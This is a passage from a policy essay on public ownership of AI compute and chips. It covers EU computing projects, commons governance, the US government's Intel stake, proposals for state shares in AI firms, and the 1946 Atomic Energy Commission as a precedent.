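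Public ownership makes much less difference further up the supply chain. JUPITER and Isambard-AI both use Nvidia's chips. The Dawn computer in Cambridge uses Intel accelerators, but TSMC made the parts that do most of the calculating. For the gigafactories, the Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. A developer who moves from Amazon to a public centre uses a different operator's computers but still depends on the same foundry and memory makers.

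During a shortage, a public order leaves fewer chips for other customers. If memory makers can supply enough memory for only a million accelerators and a government buys 50,000, everyone else gets 50,000 fewer. This may be fairer, because the government can give computing time to people who could not otherwise afford it, but it relieves the bottleneck only if the order persuades someone to build another factory. Europe's bargaining power is also limited, because its planned €30 billion, which must also pay for buildings and power, is roughly Nvidia's monthly revenue.

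Under the EU's tender rules, a European entity must lead each project, data must stay in the EU, and foreign laws must not give outsiders access to it. This control over a site could protect a hospital's records from an American court, but it can't make Nvidia deliver the next generation of chips or stop Washington from requiring a licence for them.

### Compute as a commons

Some scholars want users to govern shared computing. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) builds on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation. Ostrom found many shared resources that had lasted for centuries because a defined group of users set and enforced the rules. Her findings contradicted the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument that people inevitably ruin whatever they share.

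Hardin's problem of overusing a shared resource can also arise at a computing centre. Suppose ten laboratories share a centre, and running one more job is worth $10,000 to the laboratory that runs it but causes delays that cost each of the ten $2,000. The laboratory still gains $8,000, so it runs the job, although the group loses $10,000. If all ten do the same, each gains $10,000 from its own job and loses $20,000 to delays.

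Garrido-Merchán applies Ostrom's eight principles for a lasting commons to AI. Such a commons has clear membership, and its rules suit local conditions and match what members take to what they contribute. Members can help change the rules, and monitors answer to the members. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences. Disputes are heard quickly and cheaply, and the state lets the group organise itself. Large systems have several layers, with local groups inside wider ones.

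Shared computing meets some of these conditions easily. Unlike a fishing village, a centre can measure every hour of use and close an account in seconds. It could first warn a laboratory that used too much, then lower its priority, and suspend it only if it persisted.

NAIRR and EuroHPC, Garrido-Merchán's examples of pooled public computing, offer too little collective choice. NSF's new operations centre will gather suggestions from researchers, but researchers won't vote on the rules. Member governments, not laboratories, sit on EuroHPC's board. The Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center, which five universities own together, comes closer to collective choice. It works partly because the universities are rich and have similar needs.

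A wider membership would have more trouble agreeing on how to allocate votes. If votes are proportional to funding, a company that pays half the costs can dominate the other members. If every member has one vote, the smaller members can award themselves the computing hours that company paid for, and it will probably leave. Monitoring how members use their hours is also difficult, because a meter records how long a job ran but not whether it was medical research or preparation for a cyberattack.

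The larger difficulty is replacing the hardware. Accelerators become outdated within a few years and, unlike fish stocks, do not replenish themselves, so the members have to buy new ones from the same few suppliers. A commons without its own income therefore depends on a government or a donor, who can demand a say in return.

Lovén warns that if a cooperative offers only closed models, its operators become the new gatekeepers. He suggests requiring models whose trained parameters anyone may download. He also treats running a finished model as something one person can do without leaving less for others. That is true of the model file, which can be copied freely, but every query occupies chips that others could be using.

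### What the United States received from Intel

In August 2025 the American government agreed to take 433.3 million new Intel shares, 9.9 per cent of the company, at $20.47 each. Intel described this as an investment of $8.9 billion. The money came from grants the government had already awarded: $5.7 billion under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military.

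The US government has no seat on Intel's board and no right to information beyond what other shareholders get. It must vote with the board, with limited exceptions. It also received a five-year warrant to buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share, but may use it only if Intel's ownership of its factory business falls below 51 per cent. That condition discourages Intel from selling the factories, and is the term of the deal that comes closest to giving the government control over a bottleneck.

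Who gained from the deal is disputed. President Trump said the government had paid nothing, which is misleading because Intel received the cash. But Intel had no unconditional right to the grants. It had to reach milestones such as finishing a factory before the government paid, and the deal removed those milestones for the $5.7 billion, according to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*. The deal also cancelled the government's right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion or share in the resulting profits.

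The government gave up conditions it could have enforced if Intel failed to build its factories, in return for shares that it generally has to vote as Intel's managers wish. The exchange may have been a good financial deal for taxpayers, but it was a poor way to hold Intel accountable.

The promise to vote with the board also makes it harder for other shareholders to hold the directors to account. If the government has 10 of every 100 votes, opponents of the board need more than 50 of the other 90, or about 56 per cent of them, to win a vote. That percentage changes little if some shareholders don't vote, as long as the government does.

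By early December 2026 the government had not used its warrant. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) valued the stake at $27.1 billion, down from $61.7 billion at the end of June. Both figures assume that the government has all 433.3 million shares. It received about 275 million at the closing, according to Kasanmascheff, and Intel set aside the rest to hand over as Secure Enclave payments arrive. Intel had released about 24 million of those in 2026 as of late September. Roughly 300 million shares would have been worth about $19 billion on 1 December.

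Intel's directors had little time to consider the deal. On a call on 18 August, Commerce Department lawyer David Shapiro warned Intel not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to notes reported by Stan in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (2026). Trump wanted to announce the deal that Friday. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said he could not predict the consequences. The board described the proposed terms as unattractive in its minutes, but approved them two days later.

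Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing Intel's board and the Commerce Department over what he calls extortion. Intel says its directors negotiated and won better terms, including immediate payment. The department argues that the CHIPS Act permits such transactions. A federal judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. The public learned how the government had behaved mainly because a shareholder could sue a private company.

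### Proposals for public shares in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own a 50% stake in the large AI companies. In June 2026 he said he would introduce a bill to put those shares in a sovereign wealth fund, which would pay for public benefits and give the public a role in deciding how AI develops. Trump said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics, according to Reuters columnist Mike Dolan. Trump also told Fortune that he should have asked Intel for more.

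According to *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026), OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares but had not completed a deal as of July. The company has separately proposed a Public Wealth Fund for citizens. By June, officials had held preliminary talks with several AI companies about voluntary share transfers. Kalash also mentions reports that India might take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a developer that has used the country's public computing.

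A company can create the government's shares by issuing new ones:

new shares = existing shares × s / (1 − s)

To give the government a final stake of 5 per cent, a company must issue about 5.3 new shares for every 100 existing ones, which reduces the current owners' share of the company by a twentieth. A 50 per cent stake requires 100 new shares for every 100 existing ones and halves the current owners' share. OpenAI might give up 5 per cent to win political goodwill. Few companies would volunteer to give up half, and a law that forced them to would face a constitutional challenge over compensation.

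The two stakes also give the government different degrees of control. With 5 per cent of the votes, it can win only if many other shareholders agree, whereas with 50 per cent it can block any ordinary resolution and wins if a single other shareholder joins it or does not vote. A fund with a 50 per cent stake could demand that a developer test its models longer or sell computing to universities, but it could also demand that the developer favour the president's supporters.

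Kalash tries to keep the income from state shareholdings while avoiding political control. He would put a small stake in a separate fund, outside any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and any directors it appointed would be independent and have a narrow financial duty. Companies would get no exemption from competition or liability law, no preference in public contracts and no promise of rescue. In return for public help, the state could also ask for cheap computing for start-ups, safety testing, or copies of essential documents held in trust in case the company failed.

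Such a fund would be safer than Sanders's, but it would make companies less accountable to the public than its ownership might suggest, because a shareholder without votes receives dividends but cannot make a company answer for its decisions. Most of the accountability in Kalash's plan would come from the public-benefit conditions and from regulators and courts that could act whether or not the fund held shares.

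### One government in four roles

The American government owns shares in Intel and buys from it through the Defense Department. It also licenses exports by Intel and its competitors, and enforces competition law against all of them. Kalash argues that a government can credibly combine these roles only if it strictly separates the institutions responsible for them.

Owning shares in a company gives a government less reason to want the competition remedies that would help customers most. If a competition authority fines a company $1 billion and the company's value falls by the same amount, a government with 10 per cent of the shares loses $100 million but collects the fine, a net gain of $900 million. If the authority instead orders the company to open its technology to rivals, and this lowers its value by $10 billion, the government loses $1 billion and collects nothing. With a 50 per cent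 stake, it would lose $5 billion.

Officials don't personally gain or lose money on these shares, so the political effect may be stronger than the financial one. A president who has boasted about a rising share price won't want his own regulators to bring it down. The temptation to support the share price can also harm companies in which the state has no stake, because a decision against AMD or TSMC may raise the value of Intel.

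The Intel stake fails Kalash's main test because the Commerce Department, which holds the shares, also awards chip subsidies and issues export licences. The government has already faced a conflict of interest, because it gained as a shareholder from a deal that it had the power to stop. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel weeks after the government took its stake, and the Federal Trade Commission cleared the purchase in December 2025. Nothing public suggests that the stake affected the commission's decision, and there were ordinary reasons to allow a minority investment.

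Separating the fund from the regulators would help, but the government would still have other ways to apply pressure. It owned no disclosed Nvidia shares when Trump urged Nvidia's board to take back Jensen Huang. It also takes a percentage of the revenue from licensed chip exports to China without owning the exporters. Even if the fund had no votes and followed every rule on shareholding, the president could use licences and contracts to get what he wanted.

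### Thierer's objection to state control

Adam Thierer rejects all of these proposals, including small stakes and profit-sharing. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that markets show which ideas work by letting many companies try different ones. If the government owned part of the industry, he argues, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He expects this to harm innovation, national competitiveness and free speech, and prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

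The Intel deal partly supports his argument, because Washington chose one American chipmaker and gave its competitors a reason to worry. The argument is weaker where there is hardly any market to protect. No company is testing a rival EUV machine with paying customers, so ASML has no current EUV competitors for partial state ownership to crowd out. State ownership could still discourage the investment that might eventually produce one.

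TSMC's history is harder to reconcile with Thierer's argument. Taiwan's government provided nearly half of the company's initial capital in 1987, when private investors were reluctant. TSMC later enabled companies such as Nvidia to design chips without owning a factory, so state money helped to create competition. But TSMC had professional managers, sold to customers worldwide and soon had mainly private owners, so it is better evidence for patient public investment than for political direction.

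Much of Thierer's criticism also does not apply to public computing centres. If a centre gives computing time to 800 projects that could not otherwise afford it, more people can try out their ideas. The danger he describes would arise again if officials chose only fashionable projects or domestic champions. His case for taxes is most persuasive as a reply to Sanders. A tax on unusually high profits would raise money from every dominant supplier without giving the government a special interest in any one of them. However, it would not give anyone access to compute unless the government spent the proceeds on it.

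### The American monopoly of nuclear material

The United States has put a strategic technology under public ownership before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all the country's fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Private companies operated many of the plants under contract but could not own the material they produced. The president appointed the five commissioners, and the Senate had to confirm them.

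Congress gave this monopoly an unusually strong overseer. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee could issue subpoenas, hire its own experts and send bills to both chambers. From 1954, proposed agreements to share nuclear technology with other countries had to be put before the committee for 30 days, much as the AI OVERWATCH Act would require for chip licences.

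Few overseers of public bodies have been better equipped to detect and stop abuse than the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had access to secrets that courts and most of Congress never saw. In 1949 it spent months examining charges that David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had mismanaged the agency, and the committee's majority cleared him.

But the committee mainly wanted more nuclear weapons and reactors, so it often pushed the commission to go faster. Both bodies promoted the industry whose dangers they were supposed to control. The commission assured people living near the Nevada test site that fallout posed little danger. The committee held public hearings on fallout in 1957, but Congress did not apologise and offer compensation to these residents and to uranium miners until 1990. The committee had excellent information but gave too little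 weight to people who were not its main concern.

Congress allowed private companies to own reactors from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964. In 1974 it divided the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and in 1977 it stripped the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of its powers. The government monopoly had kept dangerous material under public control, and the officials who ran it answered regularly to elected politicians of both parties. Its safety record suggests that a public owner also needs overseers from outside the group that shares its aims and secrets.

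The same arrangement would be much harder to copy for chips than for nuclear material. Private companies built and own the chip industry, whereas the government had built the nuclear industry itself during the war. A public monopoly would also have to keep developing new accelerators as well as guard the old ones, because they soon go out of date, unlike plutonium, which remains useful for decades. Nuclear material had few civilian users in 1946, but millions of people now rely on AI chips, and a committee of 18 could not follow every decision about who gets them.

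The American monopoly also covered only American territory, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, three years after the act. The problem is more immediate for advanced chips, because Congress could nationalise every chip company in the United States and still not own TSMC's main factories, ASML's assembly halls or SK Hynix's memory plants.
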